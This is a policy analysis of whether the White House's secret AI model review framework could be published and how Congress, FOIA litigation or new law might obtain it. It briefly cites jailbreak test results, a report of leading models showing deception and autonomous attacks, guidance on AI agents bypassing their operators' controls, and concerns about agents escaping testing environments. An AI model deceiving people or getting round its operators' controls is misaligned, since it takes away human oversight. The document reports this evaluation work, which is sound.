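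Revealing company secrets mainly causes commercial harm, but it could also make developers less willing to submit models. Even from learning that a review has begun, competitors could infer that a launch is a few weeks away, though this is no longer secret once the model goes on sale.

Publishing the procedure carries smaller risks. The main one is that a developer who knows the exact threshold can aim just below it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes this weakness in rules based on the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a bill now in Congress sets it at 10²⁶. A developer can also train a model below the threshold and then use cheap additional training to make it as capable as one above it.

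### The senators' technical questions

Warren and Blumenthal asked which capabilities and risks the government tests, which benchmarks it uses and what happens when a model fails.

Officials could answer the question about capabilities and risks in public, at least by category. They named categories in May, when Commerce announced its testing agreements and its standards institute said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that reviewers check whether a model can break into networks. A more detailed list might need redaction, for example if it named a make of industrial controller that officials were especially worried about.

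The threshold is harder to publish, though export controls offer a precedent. De Mooy notes that for decades the government published limits such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, and kept its assessment methods classified. But developers can find out how well a model hacks only by testing it, which is harder than counting the bits in a key. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers finding a clear way to classify models one of the main problems regulators now face, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

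Officials could describe the threshold in words and put the score in a classified annex. They might say that a model is covered if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. This would not meet De Mooy's standard that a developer should be able to predict coverage before a training run ends. De Mooy therefore proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, alongside the classified tests. A rough screen would be enough to tell most small developers that they are not covered, and officials could update it as developers learned to get around it.

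The question about benchmarks should get a redacted answer. Officials could say what skill each test measures, roughly how many tasks it has and how they score it, and put the tasks and the pass mark in an unpublished annex. They would have some reason to withhold even the names of publicly available benchmarks, because developers who knew which ones were used could train for them. The public would have to trust that the hidden tasks were good, but outside experts with security clearances could examine them and publish a general verdict. Five other Democratic senators asked in an August letter, also posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking at all.

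The White House could publish almost all of its rules for what happens after a failure. De Mooy suggests a closed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length while reviewers gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. If time runs out before officials decide, the developer could go ahead. Publishing these rules would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The reasons for a particular decision are more sensitive, but officials can often give the conclusion without the evidence. For example, the White House did not have to publish any mathematics when, as CNA reports, it repeated on 3 December the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

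De Mooy also proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so readers could probably match many of the figures to particular models. That would matter little for models already on sale, and officials could leave out the others until they launch.

Redaction and classified annexes both have drawbacks. The officials who redact the document may be the ones whose decisions it would expose. FOIA partly addresses this by requiring agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material, but ONCD says it has nothing to release from any of the seven pages. A classified annex is more useful to Congress than to anyone else, because a senator could read the threshold in a secure room but couldn't share it with the small developers who need it.

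### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Trump's first administration faced a similar choice in 2017. When a US agency finds a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

On 15 November 2017 the White House published an unclassified charter for this process. Critics had accused the government of hoarding software flaws, and it had lost control of classified hacking tools that others then used in large cyberattacks. The Washington Times (2017) called the charter the government's first public explanation of how it made these decisions, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already obtained a redacted copy of an older version through a FOIA lawsuit. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity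 coordinator, stressed "improved transparency" and accountability for the people running the process, according to Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017).

The charter is 14 pages long, twice the length of the review framework, and most of it is procedure. It lists the agencies on the review board and the considerations they must weigh. Agencies have five business days to respond to a proposal, and disputes the board cannot settle go to the National Security Council. The charter does not identify any flaw the government holds.

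This is a good precedent for publishing who reviews a model, by what criteria and how quickly. The subject was at least as sensitive as AI testing, and the NSA, which now decides which AI models are covered, provided the secretariat. The government published its rules for keeping hacking tools, so it needs a specific reason to withhold its rules for borrowing a company's model.

The precedent is weaker on two points. A developer who reads the criteria can adjust a model to escape them, which is not possible with a software flaw. The charter's appeals are for government agencies, so it offers no example of how a company might challenge a decision about its own product.

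Publishing the rules also told the public little about results. The charter called for annual reports with an unclassified summary, but the first public count came out only in 2025. It listed 39 flaws disclosed in 2023 but not the number the government had kept secret. Publishing the AI framework could likewise show outsiders how reviews should work without revealing how any of them went.

### What government testers publish

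Government testing bodies have published results as well as rules. In September 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The September evaluation used public benchmarks and private ones that CAISI helped build. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Readers could see how large the gap was without seeing the private test questions.

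Republican senator Ted Budd cited both evaluations in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the findings helped American businesses avoid unsafe models and that open results help other researchers. He supported the NSA's role in testing, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His letter suggests that Democrats aren't the only ones asking for openness.

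The DeepSeek reports are an imperfect comparison for the June reviews. DeepSeek had already released its models for anyone to download, so CAISI had no launch date or confidential access to protect. The US government also had an obvious interest in publicising a Chinese company's failures, and may be less keen to embarrass an American one. A closer comparison is the pair of joint reports that CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published in late 2024 on their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Those reports covered cyber and biological capabilities, and came out after the companies had released the models. Reviewers can therefore test a closed American model in confidence and still publish what they found.

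Britain's AI Security Institute has continued to publish. In December 2025 it reported on trends across the models it had tested, mostly without naming them. It compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other. The public could learn from this that safeguards can improve and that experts can still defeat them, without learning how to defeat them. According to 第一财经, the institute published another report shortly before the White House briefing in August 2026, warning of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models.

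British practice shows that a government can publish test results regularly without disclosing its attack methods. It is less useful as a guide to deciding who may release what, because the institute does not regulate or license models. Leaving out model names also protects companies but leaves customers unable to tell which model took seven hours to break. Funding may matter too, since CAISI's successor has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast.

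The same report contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and shares the data. The comparison supports publishing results, but not every test. Training a model on known questions may only raise its score, whereas a car designed for a known crash test usually ends up stronger.

American agencies still publish some of their AI work. In July the standards institute launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps from developers. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. So two of the agencies behind the review framework were willing to publish general guidance on a closely related subject.

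### Should the procedure stay secret too?

The case for secrecy is stronger if the reviews mainly give the government early notice of new capabilities, as Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues. The framework would then partly describe how the United States gathers intelligence, and even dull details that might be harmless alone could be useful to an adversary in combination. A foreign intelligence service that knew which office held a model, on which days, and which companies would get it next would know where and when to try to steal it. Publishing the threshold would also reveal what level of hacking ability worries the NSA.

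The same column compares AI today with aviation in the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of research and regulation. If the science is that immature, officials may need to change the procedure every few months, and a published version could mislead companies or make officials reluctant to correct it.

However, much of the sensitive outline is already public. Trump's order gives the time limit and the agencies involved. Officials then described the framework to more than a dozen companies, including the developers best placed to game it. Several people later spoke to reporters, and a foreign intelligence service can read what they said. Withholding the text now does more to keep small developers and customers uninformed than to stop a capable adversary.

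Officials could fairly answer that an official text is more reliable than a leak, and that the companies left the briefing without copies. These points justify redacting storage sites, reviewers' names, the numerical threshold and perhaps the current list of trusted partners, but they are a poor reason to hide the criteria for choosing partners, the time limits or the appeal process. To account for changing science, officials could date each version and publish each revision.

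People briefed on the seven-page framework say it is mostly procedure. It could still contain a passage that would harm security if published, but unless their accounts are badly wrong, officials could publish most of the text with a few lines blacked out.

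## Can Congress obtain the documents?

Officials could probably publish most of the framework safely, but the law did not require them to show it to Warren and Blumenthal in October. The two senators belonged to the minority party and chaired no committee, so their letter to Bessent and Lutnick was not binding. Democrats take over the Senate's committees on 3 January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas. The administration will still have ways to delay, and the Senate has particular difficulty taking executive officials to court.

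### What a letter from the minority can do

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on its legal duties. Its *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017) gives officials their clearest justification for not replying. The office concluded that only the House, the Senate, their committees and subcommittees, and the chairmen of those panels can conduct oversight. Other members, including ranking members, may ask for information, but officials can decide whether to answer. The office also described a general policy of giving such members only what was already public or available under FOIA. Protect Democracy has received none of the framework, so Warren would receive none under that policy.

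Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, rejected the opinion, writing to Trump, "This is nonsense." *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority* (Rapallo 2026) describes how Grassley then held up the nomination of Steven Engel, Trump's choice to lead the office. The White House gave way, said the opinion was not a statement of its policy, and promised its "best efforts" to answer members of both parties.

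Two years later, the Office of Legal Counsel softened its position. *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019) advised departments to give such requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration" and accepted that members often receive more than FOIA requires. But it kept the office's main conclusion that officials have no duty to negotiate with a ranking member, and it said they can refuse if answering would be too burdensome or would reveal privileged or confidential information. By that standard, ignoring the October letter would be lawful, though discourteous.

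Officials could not easily use the Protect Democracy lawsuit to justify their silence. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army*, a 1979 case that the office discusses, a federal appeals court held that the Army could give a memo to one member of Congress and still withhold it from the public. Bessent could therefore have shown Warren the framework in confidence without weakening the government's case.

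Rapallo, a former Democratic staff director of the House Oversight Committee, argues that the office exaggerates the difference between the parties. A chairman's letter can't be enforced without a subpoena either, and any committee member can propose one. Representative Summer Lee, a Democrat, won a vote against the chairman's wishes to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Warren could have proposed a subpoena on the Banking Committee, but she would have needed Republican votes.

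### What changes in January

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56-44 majority in the Senate. The 56 include two independents who vote with the Democrats, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress’s Key Committees*.

The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a request from a committee chairman obliges the executive branch to try to meet the committee's legitimate needs, even without a subpoena. If Warren becomes a chair, she could resend the October letter unchanged, and officials would then have a duty to negotiate over it.

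Blumenthal is in line to chair the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, according to WSHU's *Democratic victories in House, Senate mean new leadership roles for CT lawmakers* (2026). He could also lead the Veterans' Affairs Committee, because Democratic rules bar a senator only from chairing two full committees. Warren is the ranking Democrat on the Banking Committee, so she is the natural choice to chair it, though Senate Democrats have not yet made their chairs official.

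Both panels can subpoena documents, because the Senate's standing rules give every committee and subcommittee that power. The rules let each committee set its own procedure. The investigations subcommittee has traditionally let its chairman issue subpoenas after notifying the senior minority member. If the Banking Committee has to vote, Warren should have enough votes, since the majority party normally holds most of the seats on each committee.

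Blumenthal would probably have an easier task than Warren, because a committee can investigate only matters within its remit. Warren could justify asking about export controls or AI risks to banks, but officials might object that the NSA's testing of models is outside the Banking Committee's remit. Blumenthal could ask about that testing, because the investigations subcommittee's remit is not limited in this way.

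Neither senator appears to have announced a plan to subpoena the framework. Hendrix and Jackson track the investigations lawmakers have promised, and their entries from late November are mostly about Nvidia and its chief executive. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats' wider agenda includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and the ties between the White House and industry. Either topic could lead investigators to the framework. But McDaniel (2026) reports in *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* that they will also have the Epstein files, the Iran war and Trump's business interests to look into. The framework, a seven-page document on model testing, may therefore have to wait.

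A House committee could act first. The chair of House Oversight usually needs only to consult the ranking member before issuing a subpoena, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. Robert Garcia of California, the likely chair, has not publicly committed to pursuing the framework. The House has an advantage over the Senate if the dispute reaches court.

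### From a subpoena to a courtroom

An inquiry would normally begin with a chairman's letter listing the records and setting a deadline. If officials refused or stalled, the chairman would issue a subpoena or ask the committee to authorise one. The subpoena would have to name the records precisely, because officials could easily object to a demand for "all documents about AI". The 31 July framework and the 24 May draft order are simple to identify from ONCD's index.

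Negotiations would then begin or continue. Officials might offer a briefing, a redacted copy or a chance to read the document in a secure room. They could not rely on the FOIA exemptions that ONCD cited in October, because FOIA does not authorise withholding information from Congress. Classification would be less of an obstacle for senators than for the public, since senators can read classified material.

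The terms of any deal would matter almost as much as access, because a committee that obtained an unclassified copy could publish it, which a reading-room offer would not allow.

Early signs suggest the negotiation will not be easy. White House counsel William Scharf warned Garcia on 9 November that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality", according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Garcia replied that Trump was "clearly hiding something".

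If talks failed, Trump could claim executive privilege, the president's asserted right to withhold certain executive branch communications and deliberations from Congress or the courts. The claim would be strongest for advice to Trump himself, such as a memo from Wiles about why the order should be voluntary. It would be much weaker for the finished framework, because officials have already described it to companies. Drafts of the June order, which the senators need most, would be easier to withhold than the framework.

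The committee could then recommend that the Senate hold an official in contempt. The Democrats would need at least four Republicans for a majority, and opponents can usually delay such a resolution unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Criminal contempt of Congress can bring a jail sentence, but the Justice Department, led by Trump's attorney general, Todd Blanche, would decide whether to prosecute. The department has long maintained that it will not prosecute officials for withholding documents over which the president has claimed privilege.

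The Senate could also try to sue. A 1978 law lets it ask a federal court in Washington to enforce its subpoenas, but excludes cases against executive officials who refuse on the basis of a governmental privilege that the executive branch has authorised. The exclusion would apply if Lutnick refused because Trump had claimed privilege over Commerce's records, but not if he refused because an answer might incriminate him personally.

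Senators might argue that they can sue under the general law that lets federal courts hear constitutional disputes. A judge could accept that argument or conclude that Congress meant to keep these fights out of court. The exclusion does not cover the House. House committees have sued executive officials several times, though the courts have never fully settled whether they have the right to do so.

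A dispute from Trump's first term suggests how long Congress might wait. In April 2019, a House committee subpoenaed records about the Commerce Department's plan to add a citizenship question to the census. Trump claimed executive privilege over the deliberative material in June. The House held the attorney general and the commerce secretary in contempt, the Justice Department declined to prosecute, and the House sued. The committee obtained the disputed documents only in 2022, under a different president. If a subpoena issued in February 2027 took equally long, the records would arrive around the start of 2030, a year after Trump leaves office.

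Political pressure might work faster than a lawsuit. Grassley won his concession in 2017 by blocking a nominee, without going to court. From January the Democrats will control which of Trump's nominees get a vote, and they could refuse to confirm officials for Commerce or the Treasury until the departments hand over the framework. That would hurt the administration immediately, but the senators would have to want these seven pages more than anything else they could get for the same votes.

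### Where the records are

The difficulty of getting a record depends heavily on who holds it.

| Holder | Records that matter | Under FOIA | By Senate subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House advisers | Internal arguments about the order; notes and logs of Trump's calls | Out of reach while Trump is in office | Strongest privilege claim; the Senate may be unable to sue |
| ONCD and the departments | The framework, drafts of the order, the questionnaire, meeting records | Available in principle, but ONCD refused on 30 October | Weaker privilege claim for finished documents; the same limit on suits |
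| AI companies | Questionnaire replies, comments on drafts, July edits, their own meeting notes | Out of reach | No executive privilege of their own; the Senate can sue |

The advisers' records are the hardest to obtain. Wiles and the staff of the National Economic Council work in the White House Office, which FOIA does not cover. The Office of the National Cyber Director accepts FOIA requests but does not process them for the White House Office, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page.

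Some of those records may not survive. In April 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. The act, passed after Watergate, makes a president's official records public property. The following month Judge John Bates ordered White House staff, including Wiles, to keep complying with it. Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act* reports that he found a substantial risk of incomplete compliance for messages on personal devices, records that the president or vice president creates, and records that the president discards. His order does not apply to Trump or Vice President JD Vance, so any notes Trump made of his calls with Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk may no longer exist.

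Companies are the most promising source. *The Table Is Set* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, says investigators may turn to private firms for emails and meeting notes when agencies resist. The companies can't claim executive privilege for themselves, and the non-disclosure agreements ONCD asked for would not normally defeat a subpoena. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic should have copies of their comments on the order and their edits to the framework. These would show what the companies asked for, which is the centre of the senators' complaint. A company worried about offending the White House might prefer a subpoena to a request, because it could then say it had no choice.

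The administration could still intervene. In the 1970s a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for records about national security wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The appeals court told the two sides to negotiate, in a decision that the Office of Legal Counsel now cites for its duty to accommodate Congress. The companies' records also lack the final framework, because officials let nobody take it away.

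### The freedom of information lawsuit

Protect Democracy could obtain the documents through a favourable ruling, without a majority in Congress. In August it asked the White House science office, ONCD, the Treasury and Commerce's export-control bureau for six kinds of record. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's complete text, its legal basis and the companies that had joined, been invited or been considered. It also covers the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE.

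ONCD replied on 17 August but did not agree to speed up the request or give a date for any records. Protect Democracy (2026) treated this as a refusal and appealed the next day. It sued two weeks later and asked the judge to order faster processing (Protect Democracy, *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The group argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so a ruling on the ordinary timetable might come after several rounds of secret reviews.

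Protect Democracy's lawsuit is narrow. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks only for the procedure, the terms and the names, and disclaims any interest in classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group did not sue the NSA or Homeland Security, two of the three agencies that lead the work under the June order, and it did not sue Commerce's standards institute. The case therefore does not cover records that exist only in the files of these three bodies.

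ONCD withheld everything it found. According to Bot Mutiny's account of ONCD's index, the office relied only on the privileges for advice and deliberation to withhold the 24 May draft order, and did not claim that releasing it would harm national security. The index also has no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the group had asked for them. Either the four defendants have no such document, or their search missed it.

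No ruling on the refusal had emerged by early December. The government must justify each exemption, and the judge can read the seven pages in private to check whether officials could release part of them. This is probably the group's best chance of getting the framework, because a procedural document should contain at least some harmless paragraphs.

The draft order will be harder to get because a draft written for Trump's signature is much closer to advice to the president than a framework that agencies wrote for companies. In November the Justice Department used the presidential communications privilege to withhold its legal memo on the jet that Qatar gave Trump. Courts treat this privilege as harder to overcome than the others, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In a separate case about a memo on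 boat strikes, a judge this autumn rejected the government's claims of attorney-client and deliberative privilege but was still considering the presidential one.

FOIA also covers only existing records, so ONCD would not have to explain why it dropped a mandatory review, even if it had to release every document requested. A committee can question a witness about that under oath.

### Changing the law

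Congress could also pass a law, as short as one paragraph, requiring the administration to publish the framework and every later version, with a classified annex for sensitive details. Reviews would stay voluntary under that law. A broader law could replace the framework altogether.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, proposed the broader kind on 7 October. MeriTalk reports that she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. These risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape secure testing environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and outside auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a covered model. Developers would have to give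 testers the access they need, disclose significant risks, and report serious incidents.

Her plan would replace the current voluntary reviews with mandatory ones that look far beyond the cyber capabilities that define a covered model under the June order. Independent auditors would also give the public a source of information other than the government and the companies. Her proposal is still an outline, so its effect on secrecy would depend on the eventual text. A law could require companies to disclose their risks while still allowing officials to keep secret how they judge those risks.

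Democratic Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes it as part of a push for stronger federal regulation and oversight. Warner had already signed the August letter asking for a public framework set out in statute. The bill will lapse on 3 January unless it passes by then, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. They could then add a requirement to publish the government's review criteria if the text lacks one.

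AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among Democrats on the core of a bill, or on whether federal rules should override state AI laws. Hashim and Irwin note that Cantwell's outline does not address state laws, and Adam Thierer of R Street said there would be no compromise until she took the issue seriously. A law that only required the framework's publication would avoid that dispute, and some conservative groups have already asked for the framework's release.

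Trump could veto either kind of law. He prefers to let the industry police itself and has kept the framework secret, so he is unlikely to welcome an order to publish it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, supporters would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Even to get the bill to Trump, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster.

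Democrats could improve their chances by attaching a publication requirement to something Trump wants. The most obvious candidate is the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which the administration says its clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, depends on. The law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since kept it in force through short extensions. When it next comes up for renewal, a majority could make publication of the seven-page framework a condition. Trump could still veto the renewal, but that would put GOLD EAGLE at risk.
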